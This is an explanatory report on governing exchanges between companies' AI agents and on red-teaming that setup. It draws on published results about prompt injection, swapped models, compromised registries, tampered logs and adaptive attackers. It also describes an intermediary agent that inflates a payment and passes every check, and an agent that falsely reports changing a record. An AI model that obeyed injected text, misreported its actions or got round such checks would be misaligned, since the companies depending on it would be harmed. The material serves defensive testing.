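#### Research logins

InCommon lets a researcher use a university login at other institutions' services. It first required members to write a statement describing their practices, but few people read or updated them. It also offered a stricter, audited level of assurance, which only a handful of universities adopted. In 2018, it replaced the statements with a short list of baseline expectations, such as an up-to-date security contact. Any member can raise a concern about another, and the steering committee can remove a member that doesn't correct the problem. The short list worked better partly because InCommon's operator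 could check much of it automatically.

eduGAIN extends this between countries. For years, many universities withheld the names and email addresses that research services needed, often because they worried about privacy law. The login succeeded, but the service couldn't tell which researcher had arrived. The federations also had no common way to handle a stolen account until they introduced a set of incident rules in the mid-2010s, which members declare that they follow. A rulebook for agents should settle both points at admission: which details each request must contain, and whom to phone at night.

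#### Health records

TEFCA is closer to the case of A, B and C because members' systems exchange sensitive data automatically. Hospitals and clinics join one of several large networks, and the networks sign ONC's *Common Agreement 2.1* (2024). ONC, the US health IT regulator, chose the non-profit Sequoia Project to maintain the agreement and test and admit the networks. The Sequoia Project (2023) announced the first networks in December 2023. Pennic (2026) reports in *HHS Welcomes VA and Defense Health to TEFCA to Unify Care* that TEFCA connected more than 110,000 clinical sites by November 2026.

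The Sequoia Project's *Consequences for QHIN Non-Compliance* (2026) lists twelve possible sanctions for a network. The mildest is feedback after a misunderstanding. Stronger sanctions include a written warning, a correction plan with deadlines, extra audits and a notice to the network's own members. The operator can also stop a network from adding members or requesting records, and termination is the last resort. When choosing a sanction, the operator has to consider the harm, the network's intent and history, and the effect on hospitals that did nothing wrong.

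Such a scale is useful to the trade association in the parts example, because expelling C for a minor breach could leave A without a carrier. TEFCA's operator published its scale almost two and a half years after the first networks joined, but an association would do better to agree on sanctions before it needs them. It also has to plan for members that leave by choice. Healthcare Innovation's *Creating Rules of the Road for QHINs Under TEFCA* shows that TEFCA's planners were already worried about stranding a departing network's customers.

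Valid credentials don't prevent a member from giving a false reason for a request. Epic, a large maker of health record software, accused the health company SelfRx of retrieving more than 100,000 records for financial gain. Epic dropped its claims in June, and SelfRx said it didn't know who had taken the records (Olsen, 2026, *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*). GuardDog Telehealth admitted improper record sharing in a court case with Epic, according to Healthcare Dive's *Interoperability*. These disputes concern the exchange of US health records in general, so they are only indirect evidence about TEFCA, but they show why a rulebook should require members to record the purpose of each request and be able to prove it later. Also in June, ONC awarded a new contract to oversee TEFCA's rules as the number of exchanged records grew (Olsen, 2026, *ONC rolls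 out new TEFCA oversight efforts*).

#### Card payments

Card networks have long divided losses between companies that don't know each other. A shop joins through a member bank, which answers to the network for the shop's conduct and can drop the shop. The shop must also meet a common security standard, but passing an audit has proved weak protection. Heartland, a payment processor, had passed its audit before it disclosed in 2009 that intruders had stolen data from as many as 130 million cards. Intruders can exploit weaknesses that the auditors missed or the company introduced afterwards.

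The card networks had more success when they tied the loss to a technical fact. US shops and banks had kept using magnetic stripes, which thieves could easily copy. From October 2015, the loss from a counterfeit card generally fell on whichever side hadn't adopted chip technology. Many shops then bought chip readers, and counterfeit fraud fell sharply in the shops that had them. A and B's clause on skipped checks also ties the loss to a technical fact.

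The delay before that change was costly, though perhaps less so than the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) suggests. The article puts US card fraud losses at over $16 billion by 2014, but the Nilson Report, a trade journal that tracks these losses, reported about that much worldwide.

### Whether rulebooks favour large members

Large companies can afford lawyers, auditors and staff to attend meetings, so they may end up writing rules that suit themselves. If an audit cost €15,000 a year, it would take 15% of the revenue of a supplier selling €100,000 of parts through agents, but only 0.15% for one selling €10 million. Otsuka and colleagues warn that strict identity rules select for resources rather than trustworthiness. They add that people whose agents are excluded will often keep using those agents through unmonitored channels.

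A dominant member can also use the rules against competitors. In 2024, Epic stopped exchanging records with some customers of Particle Health, a smaller company, because it doubted that they were requesting records to treat patients. Particle sued, alleging that Epic was protecting a monopoly, and in 2025 a judge let part of the case proceed. *Texas AG's lawsuit alleges Epic monopolizes EHR market* (Landi, 2025) describes a separate monopoly claim by the state of Texas. Neither lawsuit shows that the privacy concern was a pretext. But when a member accuses a competitor, outsiders can't easily tell whether the concern is a pretext, so someone other than the accuser should decide the complaint.

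The usual reply is that small companies do worse without a rulebook, because a large manufacturer can impose its own contract on each supplier. A supplier with twenty such customers may then face twenty different audits. Under a common rulebook, one audit could serve all twenty customers, and the supplier gets the same terms as its larger competitors. In his World Economic Forum article, Andrew Shikiar argues that trust in everyone's agents should rest on open standards, not on any single company. He heads the FIDO Alliance, which develops such standards and so has an interest in their adoption.

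This reply is convincing about the cost of audits but less so about power, because large members can still control the operator of an open standard. The trade association could give small suppliers reserved seats on its board, publish its reasons for refusing or expelling a member, and let an outside arbitrator hear appeals. It could also match the checks to the risk, as Otsuka and colleagues suggest. A supplier that only receives orders for catalogue parts might need only a verified key and a phone number, while one that handles confidential drawings would have to pass the full audit.

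## Testing the arrangement with attacks

A and B now have certificates, limited tokens, attestation, rules in front of each system, logs and a contract. A fault in any of these could stay hidden for months, because ordinary orders rarely contain anything the checks should refuse. The companies can look for faults by attacking their own connection, a practice called red-teaming. Published experiments suggest attacks to try and show how easily a good result can mislead.

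### An experiment with eight simulated organisations

In November 2026, Nguyen and Husain reported the closest published test to A and B's situation, using their design, Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI). They simulated a federation of eight organisations resembling universities. Each had its own certificate authority and five agents: four for offices such as admissions and financial aid, and one that handled all contact with other organisations. The attacks involved only two of the eight organisations, with most taking place inside one and the rest crossing from it into the other.

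The researchers tested 14 attacks, such as a stranger asking for a student's grades, and six benign cases covering normal work within and between organisations. They ran each attack in five wordings on five models, three times per combination, for a total of 75 trials per attack. Five judge models read each trial and voted on whether the system had stopped the attack, and containment is the share of trials in which they found that it had.

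The researchers started with no checks, then added them in four groups: a signature on each request, a valid certificate from a federation member, attestation, and rules on what a request may do.

| Containment | No checks | + identity | + certificates | + attestation | + rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown caller | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapped model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
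| Unauthorised write to another organisation's records | 15% | 19% | 13% | 16% | 71% |
| Prompt injection | 51% | 53% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Average of all 14 attacks | 43% | 49% | 61% | 76% | 84% |

The checks helped against the attacks they cover. Only attestation revealed the swapped model. The rule against outside writes helped less because it applies only when an agent calls the database's write function. Average containment of prompt injection barely changed because none of the checks deals with hostile text in the data an agent reads. Models varied widely, with two never resisting the injection and another resisting it 93% of the time.

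The checks did not noticeably disrupt normal work. Agents completed 82 of 90 benign trials without the checks (91%) and 83 with them (92%). Together, the checks on a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds on a laptop, or roughly 0.02% of a model call that lasts one second. The researchers did not measure how long the checks take under heavy load.

### How far these results carry over

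The 84% is an average over 14 attacks that the researchers chose, not the chance that ATI would stop the next attack on B. The full set of checks stopped eight of the 14 every time, but three of those eight were added later. Across the other 11, containment rises from 40% at the starting point to 80% with the full set. For the three added attacks, Nguyen and Husain measured only the starting point and the decisive step, and inferred the other values from how the checks work.

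The researchers treat swings of 10 to 25 percentage points as noise. For example, containment of an attack that tells an office agent to extract another office's data rose from 44% to 61% when they added the identity check, which is unrelated to that attack. The rise from 16% to 71% in containment of unauthorised writes is well outside the noise range. The early figures are less certain than the later ones, because three of the models sometimes returned empty replies in the first two rounds and the judges may have scored those replies.

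Four of the five tested models were small models from 2024. Newer models would probably refuse more of these attacks without help, which would make the checks look less useful. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, a standard attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so every defence tested on that model seemed nearly perfect. A and B therefore also need to run each attack with the defence switched off.

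Four of the five judges were also among the tested models, so some of them graded their own transcripts. The judges agreed on 96% of their votes, but they could all make the same mistakes. A judge that reads only a transcript might also believe an agent that falsely says it has changed a record. Checking the database would show whether the record had changed.

All eight organisations in the simulation ran in one process on one machine, which is its biggest limitation for A and B, so no revocation message could get lost between companies. The attestation check ran in the same process as the agent it measured, and each organisation checked its own agents. The simulation therefore shows that comparing hashes detects a swapped model if the measurement is accurate, but not that A could detect a swap on a machine at D that falsifies its reports. Like any hash chain that only its owner holds, the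 log revealed edited entries but not entries deleted from its end.

The percentages are therefore a poor forecast, but several conclusions still hold. A check in ordinary code stops exactly what it checks for, whichever model the agent uses. Valid identities and approved software do little against prompt injection. A model's own refusals vary too much to serve as a company's main protection, and the local checks add almost no overhead compared with running the model. These conclusions follow from how the checks work, and the experiment's results are consistent with them.

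### Three other tests of agent security

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) tests a design in which users register their agents with a central service, the Provider. The Provider decides which agents may contact each other and hands out one-time keys, which the agents use to set up access tokens. The researchers built eight attackers. The system refused seven of them at a specific step, for example when one presented a token issued to a different agent. The eighth had a valid token and got in, but only until the token expired or ran out of permitted requests.

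Syros and colleagues report where each attack failed, but not success rates over repeated trials. Omitting the rates is reasonable for checks that don't depend on a model's answer. Their agents also completed three ordinary tasks: scheduling a meeting, filing expenses and writing a blog post. The design added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took from 28 seconds to six minutes.

All this assumed an honest Provider. Two members of the same group and a new colleague later carried out 16 attacks from inside a compromised one (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026, *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*). The compromised Provider could, for instance, let forbidden agents talk to each other, or confirm a revocation and then ignore it.

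One of their remedies is useful to anyone who relies on a common anchor. A user registers a test agent, revokes it and then tries to reach it. If the attempt succeeds, the Provider has failed. In their experiment, the Provider corrupted 30% of requests and the auditor made three effective checks every 15 seconds. If the checks are independent, the chance that one round exposes the Provider is

1 − (1 − 0.3)³ ≈ 66%

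so detection takes 15 / 0.66, or about 23 seconds on average. The method works only if the Provider can't tell the auditor from an ordinary user, and it can't reveal whether the Provider is quietly copying private data.

The third test used a chain much like the one from A to C. In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026), a client, a patient's agent, a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent communicated through A2A to handle a medical reimbursement. The system's checks rejected 14 of 15 attacks. In the other attack, the testers changed the request partway along the chain to add permission to approve the payment. It succeeded because the software checked who had passed the request on, but not whether each step kept within the authority of the one before.

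In a separate, more worrying experiment, the hospital's agent held a secret key that the participants shared to protect the authorisation. It raised the maximum payment from €120 to €9,000, recomputed the protective code, signed the request with its own genuine key, and passed every check. B could do the same to C under a shared key, which is another reason for A to sign the delivery instruction itself. The test plan should therefore include a case in which B is dishonest.

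| Evaluation | Setting | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Husain | Two of eight simulated organisations, five models | 84% average containment over 14 attacks | Real networks and dishonest hosts |
| Syros and colleagues | Agents of different users with a central Provider | Seven of eight attackers refused, one limited by its token | A dishonest Provider |
| Laws and colleagues | The same design with a compromised Provider | 16 attacks on the original design; audits and monitoring then exposed the Provider quickly | Theft of private data by the Provider |
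| Donno and colleagues | A fixed chain of four parties | 14 of 15 attacks rejected | Chains that change while the agents work |

These results are a poor basis for ranking the four designs, because each group chose its own attacks. Even within one test, an average can hide large differences between kinds of attack. *Bounded Agents* tested its limits on combined permissions against 1,054 standard attack cases, and about 29% of the attacks succeeded overall. The limits blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 60.4% of the 510 attempts to do direct harm succeeded.

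### What A and B should attack

The companies should run the tests on copies of their systems, with invented drawings and a separate root key so that no test order becomes a real one. They also need written permission from C and D, whose computers the attacks will reach.

Before each test, A and B write down what result counts as a pass and which records will decide it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) recommends this for any statement about an agent and allows three verdicts: supported, contradicted and undecidable. If B's log for the hour of the test is missing, the verdict is undecidable, and the companies shouldn't count it as a pass.

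Tests of checks written in ordinary code need variety more than repetition. Sending the same unsigned order 75 times tests little more than sending it once. Testers learn more by trying a certificate for A's agent that C signed, a token that expired a second ago, and an order for €18,000.01 under a token for €18,000. They should repeat these tests at every enforcement point, because the order system behind B's gateway may lack a check that the gateway makes. Nguyen and Husain, for example, checked the caller's certificate and the agent's configuration only where a request first entered the federation.

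Tests of an agent's behaviour need more variety, because a narrow test may show only that one model recognises one malicious sentence. B should test its current model, its emergency backup and the model it plans to install next. Different people should write the attacks, in every language that B's customers use, and place them in order comments, attached catalogues and earlier messages that the agent may have stored.

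The testers should then look for the effect of each attack in the systems themselves. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), a study of web agents, counts an attack as successful when, for example, the target information has reached the attacker's log. It also records whether the agent encountered the hostile text. If B's agent never opened the attached catalogue, the trial doesn't show how it would have responded.

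### How to count the results

Suppose B's agent resists an attack in all 75 trials. The true failure rate p could still be above zero, since the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 75 trials this is 3.9%. At a success rate of 4%, an attacker who can make 25 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.96²⁵).

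The trials in the ATI experiment were also not independent. Three runs of one wording on one model will often end the same way, and five wordings of one attack share the same idea. The same clean result supports very different conclusions depending on what the testers treat as independent:

| Counted as independent | Number | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Every trial | 75 | 3.9% |
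| Every combination of model and wording | 25 | 11% |
| Every wording | 5 | 45% |

*evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, warns that treating repeated samples as independent makes the error look smaller than it is. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tested agents with 600 requests reworded from 60 originals, and avoided this problem by grouping the requests by original when it calculated the uncertainty. *RadOnc-Agent* (2026), an evaluation of AI in radiotherapy, based this calculation on the number of distinct scenarios or patients when it observed no failures.

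When a test records no failures, the usual formula for error bars gives an error of zero, however few trials there were. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this method for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. In one of the tests in *SentinelAgent*, a working prototype caught all five attacks and blocked none of 23 legitimate steps. Even if every step were independent, the prototype could still miss up to 45% of such attacks and refuse up to 12% of legitimate steps.

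To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, B needs about 300 different attacks and no successes. The attacks should resemble those B expects, since stopping 300 variations on a harmless trick would not show that B can stop a clever one. To learn whether a new check helps, B should run the same cases with and without it and compare the results in pairs, as *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends. Differences in difficulty between cases then largely cancel out.

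### Revocation, missing log entries and changed software

A revocation test should not pass just because the receiver confirms that the revocation arrived. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) sent a revocation to two receivers that each controlled four gateways. Both receivers confirmed and stored the message, but the researchers had cut the second one off from its gateways. Of the 225 calls made with the revoked authority, 112 still took effect. These were the calls that the researchers had assigned to the four cut-off gateways, so the figure does not estimate how often revocation fails. It does show that a receiver's confirmation can be accurate while half the gateways still accept the revoked authority.

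A and B should therefore revoke a test agent and keep sending small orders in its name through every route. Their contract gives B 15 minutes to block the agent, but software can be much faster. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) tested a component that checked for revocations every five seconds and measured a longest delay of 5.2 seconds. When the component was cut off from the revocation service, it refused requests once its stored information had expired. B should also test how its own system handles a lost connection to the revocation service.

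Revoking too much also counts as a failure. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) describes an agent that has authority from two sources and should keep what one gave it if the other withdraws. It also shows that a revocation confined to one organisation can miss an agent further along the chain. If C is delivering for both A and E and A withdraws its order, C should stop A's delivery and still make E's.

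To test B's log, someone outside the team that runs it should secretly stop some entries before B's system writes them, delete others from the end and invent a few. These changes are harder to detect than edits to existing entries. Zhao cites an experiment with 28 missing or invented entries in which a hash chain kept by the agent's own software revealed none, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28. After the tampering, A and B check each log for entries missing from the other. They also compare both logs with the actual orders and deliveries, because comparing only the logs would not reveal an action missing from both.

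For the configuration test, B changes its agent's model, then one sentence of its instructions, then one tool. After each change, A tries to send the agent an invented drawing. In the hardest version, the machine runs the new model but reports the old hash. If B's evidence comes only from the host's own software, the arrangement will fail this test, and A should keep its real drawings away from that agent.

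| Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| False identity or excessive authority | Every enforcement point refuses every bad request and accepts a correct one sent straight afterwards |
| Hostile text in orders and attachments | No address changes, no records leave and no order passes a limit, even if the agent obeys the text |
| Revocation | After 15 minutes, no call by the revoked agent takes effect anywhere, and A's other agents still work |
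| Revocation with one enforcement point cut off | That point refuses orders once its revocation list expires |
| Log omission | The comparison finds every removed or invented entry and flags no genuine one |
| Changed configuration | A withholds the drawing after every unapproved change, including a false report, and sends it to every approved version |
| Ordinary trade | B wrongly refuses no more than 3 of 300 past orders, and staff can explain each refusal |

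These marks are choices, and a company with more at stake could set stricter ones. The last row matters because a system that refuses everything would pass most of the others. That row also needs hundreds of orders, because with only 90 benign trials, as in the ATI experiment, the checks could make several per cent of normal tasks fail without anyone being able to tell.

The companies should repeat the affected tests whenever either side changes a model, a tool or a rule.

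### When the attacker adapts

A fixed set of attacks measures protection only against attackers who don't adapt. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases against an agent running on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testers then developed attacks for that model on some of the tasks and tried them on others, where the best one succeeded in 81% of cases. Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five malicious tasks, from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25.

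Defences that pass fixed tests can fail against an attacker who adapts. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that some of the strongest performers on standard attacks let through up to 50% of attacks once the attacker could watch the results and revise the text. Better models have not removed the problem. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the largest budget tested. A success rate therefore means little unless testers also report how many attempts the attacker had.

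An attacker doesn't need to practise on B's agent either. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest where more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models and succeeded against every one. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones. An attacker could develop an attack on a robust public model and send it to B once, so B can't count on seeing a long series of failed attempts first.

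Checks outside the model have held up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive attacker to test nine arrangements meant to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model eventually broke, while a filter in ordinary code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But filtering for known secrets is easier than checking orders, and B's order system can't detect when an otherwise valid order is for the wrong bearing.

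A and B should give their testers the rules, feedback after each attempt and several weeks to work. The testers should develop attacks on one set of tasks and keep another set for the final measurement. They should also show that their methods work on an undefended copy of the agent. *RAISED* (2026), which describes a training method against prompt injection, reports a failed automated attack but does not count it as evidence of robustness, because the attacker received no useful signal for improving its attempts. If the testers break through, B should repair the fault and then have them write new attacks, because the repair may stop only the old ones.
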